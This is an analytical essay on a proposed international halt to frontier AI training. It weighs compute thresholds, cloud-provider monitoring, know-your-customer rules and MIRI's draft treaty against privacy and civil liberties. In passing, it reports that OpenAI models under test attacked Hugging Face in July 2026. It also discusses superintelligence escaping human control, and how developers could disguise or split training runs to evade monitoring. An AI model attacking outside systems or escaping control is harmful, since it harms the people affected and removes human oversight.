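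Howard also argued that limits on training would require global surveillance of all computers, since volunteers could train a model together over the internet on gaming machines. He quoted the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who had written that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit's own proposal avoids this by covering only specialized data-center chips. Howard's objection is therefore decisive only if volunteers can match those chips, or if algorithms improve until home computers are enough, as MIRI's researchers fear they might.

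Howard opposes a halt, although it would avoid much of the concentration he describes. No company would have a more powerful model to keep for itself. In June 2026, in a thread that Willison quoted on his weblog, Howard wrote that people should not try to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but should "open it up and democratize it". He added that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should make sure its own staff can't use it. In 2023 he had argued that "we have time", citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. That estimate is much harder to defend now. Anyone who fears losing control of self-improving systems would also be more alarmed by many groups building them than by a few.

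Others who worry about AI are less hostile to open models than this dispute suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes restrictions on open models as collateral damage of policies with other aims. It also estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. A halt would let open models catch up unless the treaty also banned publishing models as strong as the closed ones.

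### Regulatory capture

Howard also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. This is a separate risk, since expensive rules or rules that keep models secret can concentrate power even under an honest regulator. He thought a licensing board for AI could become "the most powerful group in the world", and he cited OpenAI, whose employees had helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an example of the industry's influence.

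Anderljung and colleagues suggest remedies such as staff rotation, independent experts, and waiting periods before former regulators may work for the industry. They also recommend hiring officials who understand AI well enough not to depend on companies' explanations. These remedies address lobbying and lack of expertise, but don't help if a government uses the agency for its own ends, as critics suspect happened in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

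OpenAI's later conduct complicates the charge that it wanted licenses to keep rivals out. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. Perhaps he had never wanted a barrier, or perhaps a new administration hostile to regulation made one impossible. Large companies also have commercial reasons to support openness. Free models, for example, create demand for Nvidia's chips. ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI and Google joined a letter on open-weight models that Nvidia hosted and 77 organizations had signed, but Anthropic and Amazon did not. Incumbent support is therefore a reason to check a policy for capture, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad.

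A full ban gives a regulator fewer chances to grant favors than a licensing system does. But MIRI's draft would still require approval for mid-sized training runs, and someone would have to decide when the halt could end. Anyone trying to capture the regulator would gain most from influencing those decisions.

Some organizations prefer to address market concentration through competition law. Open Markets Institute's *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* describes a report the institute published with the Mozilla Foundation on how the largest technology companies own the main inputs to AI, including cloud computing, chips and data. EFF also favors antitrust enforcement and open-source AI. In 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, EFF opposed entrenching the largest companies with "AI licensing schemes". It probably meant payments to copyright holders for training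 data, which it criticizes elsewhere, so the comments are weak evidence of its view of safety licenses.

### Regulating uses

At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating AI where "technology meets society", with stricter rules for riskier uses such as influencing elections. The proposal suited IBM, which sells AI to businesses, but many digital-rights organizations take a similar approach for other reasons. In 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European groups, and Access Now, which defends digital rights worldwide, joined more than 100 organizations in asking the EU to ban uses such as predictive policing and facial recognition in public places. In 2025 EFF asked for narrow rules on generative AI that are "proportionate to actual harms".

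When the EU finished its AI Act in 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights. The main objections from Access Now, EDRi and ARTICLE 19 were to gaps in the bans and exceptions for police, border control and national security, not to the compute threshold. The ACLU similarly criticized the White House's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, saying that security agencies must not be left to police themselves. A halt enforced through security controls would give a larger role to agencies that these organizations think current law already restrains too little. They could accept the goal of a halt but oppose having intelligence services run it.

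Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a version of the argument for regulating uses when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. He objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure but keeps the same compute threshold.

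Supporters of regulating development reply that some dangers arise before anyone puts a model to use. Howard had argued that a model is only a mathematical function, so developing one can't be harmful in itself. But developers connect models to tools and let them act during testing, so a model can do harm while it is still being developed. OpenAI's models were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and rules for hospitals, employers or police would not have applied to them. Separately, Senator Hirono noted in 2023 that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator can't sort tools by use in advance.

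Regulating uses has drawbacks as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that it can discourage customers from adopting AI, which burdens developers indirectly. It also notes that rules aimed at models go out of date quickly because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Which approach better protects privacy depends on whose use the law covers. Use rules can open the police to scrutiny by requiring them to document their algorithms, but they can also subject a chatbot company's customers to scrutiny by requiring the company to check each customer's intentions.

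### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is listed as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper states that listing doesn't imply agreement with all of it. In July 2024 she published a technical critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Ansari quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

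Developers can get more capable models without a large training run. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. They can also spend more on inference, the computing a model does when it answers, for example by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gain has limits, because most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4.

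Hooker suggested thresholds that adjust as models change and an index that combines several measures of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended compute thresholds two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), though they accepted part of the argument she would make. They call thresholds "one tool among many" and see them as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. Compute is useful for this because it tends to rise with ability and because developers can estimate it before training, whereas tests of what a model can do require an existing model. They also recommend studying "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms.

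Heim and Koessler's defense of thresholds as a filter is fairly convincing for laws like the EU's. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, officials can designate that model separately. The defense does not justify a halt, which would use the threshold as a ban. Harmless models above the threshold would be illegal, and a single dangerous model below it could defeat the purpose of the treaty. Hooker's critique is therefore more damaging to a halt than to the reporting rules she was criticizing.

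Her critique also strengthens the surveillance objection. To count inference, a regulator would need to know how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it, and most use is by customers who have no part in building AI. The obvious way to fix the gaps in a training threshold would extend monitoring from a few developers to many users.

### Statements that come close to a halt

Some digital-rights organizations have supported bans on building particular technologies. In 2021 ARTICLE 19 called for a ban on the design, development, sale and use of systems that claim to recognize emotions, because it considers them incompatible with human rights. It did not ask for data center inspections. Governments can enforce much of such a ban by monitoring the market, because companies have to sell emotion recognition products.

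EPIC's closest precedent dates from 2018, when a coalition it had founded published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. The guidelines would oblige an institution to terminate an AI system if human control of it is no longer possible. Proponents of a halt could agree with this principle but think that termination would come too late for a superintelligence. Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC in 2018, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which asked the Federal Trade Commission in March 2023 to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The center relied on consumer-protection law, which gives officials no power to track chips or monitor researchers.

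These statements, and those of the ACLU, Access Now, CDT, EDRi, EFF and Mozilla on licenses, open models and security agencies, predate the superintelligence bills of September 2026, and none takes a position on a halt. EFF, CDT and Mozilla would have the clearest reason to oppose a treaty like MIRI's, because strict limits on training would stop anyone from developing stronger open models. That objection would remain even if verification protected privacy perfectly. Such verification might go much further toward satisfying the ACLU or EDRi if courts could review the inspectors and security agencies got no exemption.

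## 2024: what monitoring data centers and cloud customers reveals

Groups such as the ACLU and EDRi would judge a halt partly by what its inspectors could learn about people. In early 2024, two research teams published papers on what governments could learn by monitoring chips and cloud companies. Lennart Heim was a lead author of both. Any halt that governments enforce through data centers would rely on the methods these papers describe, though neither team proposed a halt.

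### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues, whose February 2024 paper explained why regulators would target chips, describe three uses for that control.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and with how much compute. Cloud companies could report very large jobs, and an international registry could track each AI chip through every resale. Allocation means influencing who gets chips. A government could reserve computing time for poorer countries, or buy most of the leading chips and release them at whatever pace it thought safe. Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a small group, so that nobody could link thousands of them. They could also make chips that stop working when an official license expires.

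The researchers disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable, and they call the enforcement hardware "highly speculative". Because people do so much of their lives on computers, they write, naive monitoring of what those computers run could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. A regulator that collected details of every leading company's training runs would attract spies, and its staff could carry the knowledge to a competitor. Under a halt, such a leak could help someone build the forbidden system. Sastry and colleagues also worry that officials, or companies that had captured them, could use control over compute to suppress dissent and entrench existing inequalities, and that hackers might hijack a remote off switch. They leave open whether anyone should have the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

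"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five safeguards. Governments should leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone, use methods that protect privacy, reserve these controls for harms too large to put right afterward, and review the rules at least once a year. They should also write limits into law, including limits on what information regulators may demand, with court review and public reports. The secret letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how much these legal limits matter.

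Exempting small users does the most to protect ordinary people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that roughly 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centers, and they argue that no consumer, university laboratory or startup would train a model with 10^26 FLOP. But that argument would not hold at the approval threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, which is 10,000 times lower.

### What a cloud provider can see

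Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies act for regulators much as banks do to fight money laundering. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules. The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and read privacy policies to find out what such companies already know.

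- **Customer identity.** Providers hold names, email addresses, bank details and sometimes government identity documents. They also log the places and devices from which people connect, and some web cookies describe sites that a user visited earlier. Customers can falsify much of this.
- **Billing.** The provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time gives the most compute the customer could have used. Customers can hardly falsify these records.
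- **Power draw.** Chips use much more electricity when they are working, so a meter shows when they are busy and roughly how hard they work. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake something else, such as a climate simulation, for AI training.
- **Network traffic.** Providers can measure how much data moves between machines, where it goes and when. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. A training run has little contact with the internet, while a model that serves customers is always answering them.
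- **Workload type.** By combining these signals with readings of how busy each chip's processor and memory are, a provider can guess whether a job is training a model, running one or doing something else. Some providers already collect the readings.
- **Code and data.** Providers normally cannot keep or inspect these, and Heim and colleagues reject giving them direct access. They would rather have customers prove particular facts about a job by cryptographic means.

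Companies already have most of this information in their records, apart from the code and data, so cloud monitoring would not be a wholly new surveillance system. It would, however, require companies to keep the records, interpret them and hand some of them over. Heim and colleagues would often let providers hold the records and report only when they suspect a violation or the law compels them, although regulators could demand routine reports on very large training runs. Legally compelled disclosure can be extensive, and they note that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

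The scheme also works worst for the companies a halt would most need to stop. Google and Meta run their own data centers, so each is both the provider and the developer it reports on, and would have a strong incentive to file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs and perhaps direct inspections. Without them, cloud monitoring would be more reliable for companies that rent computing power than for those that own the data centers.

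### The 95 percent figure

Heim and colleagues report that software trained to classify computing jobs reached 95 percent accuracy "at distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari presents this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the data behind the figure support a narrower claim.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 jobs that researchers ran on a university cluster and labeled by hand. Every job trained a neural network of a known kind, and the task was to identify the kind from about a minute of readings such as temperature, power and memory use. A classifier trained on these jobs learns to tell one kind of neural network from another, but not to tell AI from other computing, such as weather forecasting, let alone a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

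Nobody was trying to fool the classifier, either. Heim and colleagues point out that real customers use far more varied software and hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, ten of them forbidden, and its classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and raise about 500 false alarms. A developer could also disguise a run, though the run would be less efficient, or split it among several providers. According to Ansari, splitting makes classifiers less accurate, and nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

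The experiment supports the privacy objection more than it supports the usefulness of monitoring. One of the simple methods that Tang and colleagues tried identified the right network 93 percent of the time without access to the code. More than 1,400 of the jobs used U-Net, a network designed for medical images, and a few dozen used networks made for modeling molecules. Someone with such readings could guess that a customer was analyzing scans or searching for drugs, at least if the customer used a well-known design. Heim and colleagues concede in a footnote that such technical readings could expose details of a customer's data.

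### A frontier laboratory and a university hospital

Suppose a frontier laboratory rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days to train its next model, and a university hospital rents 64 for 30 days to train software that finds tumors in scans. As before, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second.

| Layer | Frontier laboratory | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | A company that regulators already know, and the employees who manage its account | The hospital, and the researchers who log in |
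| Billing | At most 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | At most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Power draw | About 35 megawatts for the chips alone, nearly constant for months | About 45 kilowatts, hard to pick out from other customers' use |
| Network traffic | Constant exchange among all the chips, with hints of how the company divides up its model | A large upload of data; if the hospital later runs the software there, the times and addresses from which clinics send scans |
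| Workload type | A very large training run, and perhaps clues to secret methods | Probably image analysis |
| Code and data | The model itself, and the data it learned from | Patients' scans, possibly with their names |

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the hospital's bill is enough to show that it could not have reached the limit. Its 64 chips would need about 50 years to get there, so nobody has a reason to look at anything else. At MIRI's approval level of 10^22 FLOP, the same chips could reach the limit in about 43 hours. The bill cannot show whether the hospital trained fifty small models or a single one that needed approval, so an inspector would have to study the network traffic and chip readings or question the researchers. Lowering the threshold therefore covers more customers and exposes more about each of them.

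A lower threshold also makes evasion easier. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold slightly above today's largest models is hard to evade, because a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten big providers without anyone noticing. A run of 10^22 FLOP would be easy to split. To catch it, providers would have to pool their records, so information about a customer such as a hospital would leave the one company it had chosen to trust. Heim and colleagues want providers to share this information in a way that protects privacy, but they list how to do so as an unsolved problem.

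Billing and power records mostly concern organizations, so officials enforcing a halt with only those two layers would learn little about anyone's private life. The exception is when the customer is an individual, such as a freelance journalist who rents a few chips to search leaked documents. Monitoring network traffic and workload type mainly threatens trade secrets, though traffic can become personal once a model is in use, because the network addresses may belong to patients at home. Inspecting code and data can expose people who never dealt with the cloud company and would not know that anyone had looked. Customer identity always involves individuals, since somebody has to open the account, and it is the layer the US government tried to make companies collect.

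### The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers and to keep or report that information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the rule to an order that President Trump issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report large training runs, so the measure against hacking had a second purpose before it was proposed.

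The proposal would have required American providers of rented computing and their foreign resellers to verify who their foreign customers were, and to tell the Commerce Department when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had a year to set up a program for collecting personal information on current and prospective customers (Mondaq, 2024). According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, they would have had to track the identity of all customers, presumably because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the commerce secretary could also have granted exemptions and set prohibitions or conditions for customers from particular countries.

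The identity check raised a privacy problem because it applied to rentals of any size. A student in Nairobi who rented one cheap server for a website would have faced the same kind of check as a company renting thousands of AI chips. Two weeks later, Sastry and colleagues wrote that identifying only the direct buyers of enormous amounts of AI compute would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. That is plausible, but such a rule would be much narrower than the one the department had just drafted. Heim and colleagues distance themselves from the broad version and cite a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, for the criticism that it would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy issues and make American providers less competitive.

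The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, and Biden left office without finalizing it. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order that Trump had signed. Ansari, writing in 2026, treats the episode as a working precedent for customer checks in cloud computing. The precedent is weak because Biden's order only told the department to propose rules, and no provider had to follow them while he was president.

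Foreign governments would probably have resisted as well. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States because they did not protect privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the country where the customer is based, which would pass on some of the information. Brazil's authorities, rather than Washington's, would then hold the records of a hospital in São Paulo. This would answer much of the objection about sovereignty, though a Brazilian dissident might prefer that her own government not have her records. Other countries would also have to trust Brazil's reports, which would be hard for governments that believe one defector could endanger everyone.

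## 2025: draft treaties to halt development and the powers they need

If cloud providers reported only to their customers' own governments, other countries would have to trust those governments. In the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues assume that rival powers won't trust one another, and they give the United States and China their own means of checking everyone. The treaty's fifteen articles describe in unusual detail the powers a halt would need, so critics can examine whom each power would affect. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will to adopt the draft doesn't exist yet.

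### Training runs

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model or order a pause.

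The first liberty at stake is the privacy of the people in the training data. A hospital training a model on 64 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in under two days. If it were in São Paulo, American and Chinese officials could look at Brazilian patients' scans. Inspectors could not take data away, a log would record their access, and the technical body could presume approval for medical work. These rules do more to stop inspectors from copying the scans than from seeing them. Copies of the model could also expose patients' data, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data and the technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

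Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A research group that exceeded them by miscounting its operations would at first be suspected of the treaty's most serious violation.

Companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, which newcomers could not match. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and point out that many are open-weight, so nobody can recall them. Closed models could be recalled, but Scher and colleagues leave them running so that people keep the benefits of current AI.

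Further training of an old model has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. A newcomer in Jakarta could download gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and, with the inspectors' approval, train it further using up to 2 percent as much compute. This narrows the gap but leaves the newcomer dependent on what others chose to release. The cutoff would also give companies that expected the treaty a reason to finish their largest runs first, which few companies outside the two leading countries could afford to do.

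### Finding the chips

Within 120 days, each member would have to bring every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller groups could use their relocated chips remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and announce each transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

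The search for these chips would affect civil liberties more than the register would. Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of finding chips at different cluster sizes. Satellite images, sales records and ordinary inspections work very well for a site with 100,000 chips, but satellites and electricity meters are no help for a site with 16. The methods they rate as very useful for finding clusters that small inside a country are compulsory reporting, paying owners to hand chips over, monitoring the black market, and sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers. They expect to locate the largest clusters on the first day and to need about two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. They also say the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Lowering the limit would thus shift surveillance from satellite images towards undercover police work.

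Article VII covers monitoring at the declared sites, which could include cameras, resident inspectors and hardware that lets the two leading governments switch chips off remotely. Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, might get lighter inspections with less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, but concede that it could look unfair. Groups such as EDRi and the ACLU would see it as the familiar exemption for security agencies, since it would give a spy service more privacy than a hospital.

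### A council of two

The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may join its discussions by invitation. Only the council can amend the treaty, and other treaty members may only make recommendations. If delay would be dangerous, the technical body's director can act alone to change the thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days.

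Any member that suspects cheating may ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to the suspected site, but the council has to approve it by consensus. The United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, while India would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The two leading powers would rely on their intelligence services to watch each other. Every member would also promise not to interfere with other members' lawful "national technical means", which the draft defines to include cyber and signals collection. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contained a similar promise, but both parties to that treaty could spy on each other. A country without satellites or a large intelligence service would accept foreign monitoring and get little in return.

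The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has a council of 15 instead of two. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference in which every member has one vote would fill the other ten by region. The council would decide most matters by majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the great powers. A developer could train a model if the agency neither answered its request nor extended the review within 30 days. The agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

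This version addresses much of the complaint about who makes the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and can change the rules more quickly. They are probably right that Washington and Beijing would resist being outvoted on their own security. But that is a judgment about what powerful states would accept, and the technology doesn't require a smaller council.

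### Limits on research

The training limits would gradually fail if people kept finding ways to train better models with less computing. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across scattered computers, or improve the design and manufacture of AI chips. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, and they would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

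These rules restrict speech and inquiry, and the precedents Scher and colleagues cite show how contested such restrictions are. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this violates the First Amendment, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. They also cite the controls on encryption that Daniel Bernstein challenged with EFF's help. These examples show that a government can impose such limits, but digital-rights groups would call the encryption controls a mistake.

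To verify the research ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organizations that do similar work. They could also track where former AI researchers work. Officials from a researcher's home government might sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, but that would not reassure someone who had left China for political reasons and now had to answer a Chinese official's questions. Informants would get strong protection, including asylum for themselves and their families.

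Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Companies that make AI hardware employ about a million people, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft doesn't specify which of these people it would cover. Officials could cover the first group with a few thousand interviews, but if they included researchers in neighboring fields and chip engineers, they would be monitoring a whole profession.

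### Why the 16-chip limit would shrink

Scher and colleagues accept these restrictions because better algorithms would keep shrinking the number of chips that is safe to leave unmonitored. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, the rate they use, a limit of 16 H100s has to fall to about 0.6 chips after three years.

The threefold figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. In December 2025 the same MIRI team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which included later stages of training and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI puts the rate at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that all such estimates are very uncertain. The table applies the same formula to each rate, using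 MIRI's estimate that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers.

| Yearly gain | Safe limit after one year | Time until the limit is one H100 | Time until it is one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 5.3 chips | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's higher possibility) | 1.6 chips | 14 months | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 16 times (MIRI's low estimate) | 1 chip | 1 year | 1.4 to 1.8 years |
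| 60 times (MIRI's high estimate) | 0.3 chips | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |

The higher rates probably overstate what would happen during a halt. They measure how fast developers match abilities that a leading model has already shown, often by learning from its outputs, and a halt would stop new leading models from appearing. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also thought its estimate was too high. But developers could still copy existing models, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like it would reduce a safe limit of 16 chips to about two, perhaps without warning.

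Stopping research would require officials to monitor researchers, but if research continued, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or abandon the halt. Astral Codex Ten also raises the possibility of altering consumer chips so that they can't train AI, which one reader called frightening because it would control what he did on his own machine. Restricting research affects far fewer people than monitoring home computers, but affects them more deeply because it concerns what they may think about and publish.

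A research ban would not guarantee that home computers stay private either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with commonly available hardware could develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Progress could also spread from countries that never joined. If either happened, the technical body would lower the chip limit, and people would live under both restrictions. According to Epoch AI, most of the gains may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A ban that covered data would involve many more people than a ban on algorithm research alone, and the draft's definition of training methods already includes collecting and generating data.

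Delaying a halt would also extend monitoring to how people use AI models. The draft mostly leaves the use of existing models alone because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that using them could bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that once someone trains a model that can do serious AI research, a halt would also need more invasive controls on its use. Sanders and Casar said in September 2026 that models can already automate such research. If that is correct, a halt adopted now would have to check what customers ask their chatbots to do.

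### Countries that refuse or leave

A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also need authorization to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology, a category that includes smartphone processors. If necessary, the coalition could bar it from renting chips or using AI models in member countries. In a post about countries outside the treaty, MIRI proposes import bans on their AI services and says that researchers who move there to do forbidden work should risk arrest. An engineer from a country outside the coalition who had trained in California could therefore face arrest for going home to do that work.

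The draft lists sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to take before any use of force. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action, even in a country that had not signed. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterward, but it needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

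Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Whether it permits a strike against a danger that hasn't yet appeared has long been disputed, and weaker states have the most to lose from a broad reading. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, say that force may be necessary against a state that insists on going ahead, and that saving humanity would justify even a war if that state escalated. They expect nearly every government to comply willingly once it understands the danger. If they are wrong, the treaty would depend on threats against governments that remained unpersuaded.

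The consequences of leaving would be almost as severe as those of refusing to join. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. The draft makes chip-making equipment harder to obtain than chips, even for members, because a country might build a chip industry under the treaty and then withdraw. Both the United States and China would have to agree to every transfer, which is a serious obstacle for India or Brazil if either wants to make its own AI chips.

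### The reply about authoritarianism

Critics had raised the charge of authoritarianism before the draft appeared. In July 2025 the blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* called an earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warned that the "cure may be worse than the disease". Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could leave a superintelligence in the hands of a few people, while a halt would give the world time to build institutions first. They add that governments already conduct surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

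Their comparison only works if the superintelligence obeys someone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* supports the concern. It argues that a privately built AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governance, and that either makes autocracy a serious danger. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone on the present course could make a superintelligence obey. If they are right, the alternative to the treaty is extinction, and the risk of a corporate dictatorship adds little to the case for it. If they are wrong, that risk is real, but the main reason for a halt lasting decades is weaker. Someone who is unsure can give some weight to each danger, but not full weight to both.

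Most of the safeguards they mention are missing from their own draft. Multilateral control would at first be held by two governments, one of them a one-party state. The powers could widen, because the technical body can redefine restricted research unless the council objects. A state that attacks must publish its reasons, but reports on researchers go to the council. Only governments can use the dispute procedure, so scientists could not use it to challenge the technical body's ban on their field. Negotiators could fix much of this by adding a court, published decisions and an expiry date for emergency powers, but they could hardly remove the interviews or the chip searches without weakening the halt.

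The reply also does not address the use of existing AI for repression. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance and propaganda among the dangers of advanced AI, but the draft allows today's models to keep running and does not limit how police use them.

Whether a halt would allow time to build better institutions depends on who would use that time. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and a globally monitored project can proceed, but they leave the details open. Readers of their announcement disputed whether the draft includes a plan for ending the halt. *Alignment to Evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would set the terms for ending a halt and that authoritarians could capture the project that followed. That danger is real, but rivals who must both consent to restarting are harder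 to capture than a single company is today.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler answer in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* They say that a ban imposed now would intrude on the average person no more than nuclear controls do, and that laptops might become capable of meaningful AI development in perhaps ten years. If a leading model takes 20,000 H100s and the yearly gain is threefold, a home computer could do the same work in about ten or eleven years, which matches their guess. If the yearly gain is 16-fold, it could do so in about four years. Their reassurance is plausible for a ban that takes effect soon, at least for people outside AI research, but becomes less plausible with each year of delay.

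When Scher and colleagues announced the draft, they promised to examine the risk that it might enable authoritarianism. By early September 2026, MIRI's technical governance team had published posts on cheating, on countries outside the treaty and on monitoring that protects privacy, but no title on its blog mentioned authoritarianism. The team may have addressed the subject elsewhere, but it had plainly put more work into how the treaty might fail than into how governments might abuse it.

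### Other proposals of 2025

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much less intrusive halt in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of a running system at 10^20 operations a second, and suggests that security features in the chips could enforce the caps. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm and set stricter safety standards for riskier systems.

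A run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $560 million at $2 an hour for an H100, a thousand times as much as a run at MIRI's limit. No university, hospital or startup would come near the cap, so regulators would need to monitor only a handful of companies. Poorer countries could develop AI far more freely than under the MIRI draft. But the cap is above the largest known runs of early 2025, so it would permit stronger models than existed when Aguirre wrote. Better algorithms would also make it less effective each year unless governments lowered it. MIRI's draft addresses that problem by limiting research, which makes it more thorough and much harder on civil liberties.

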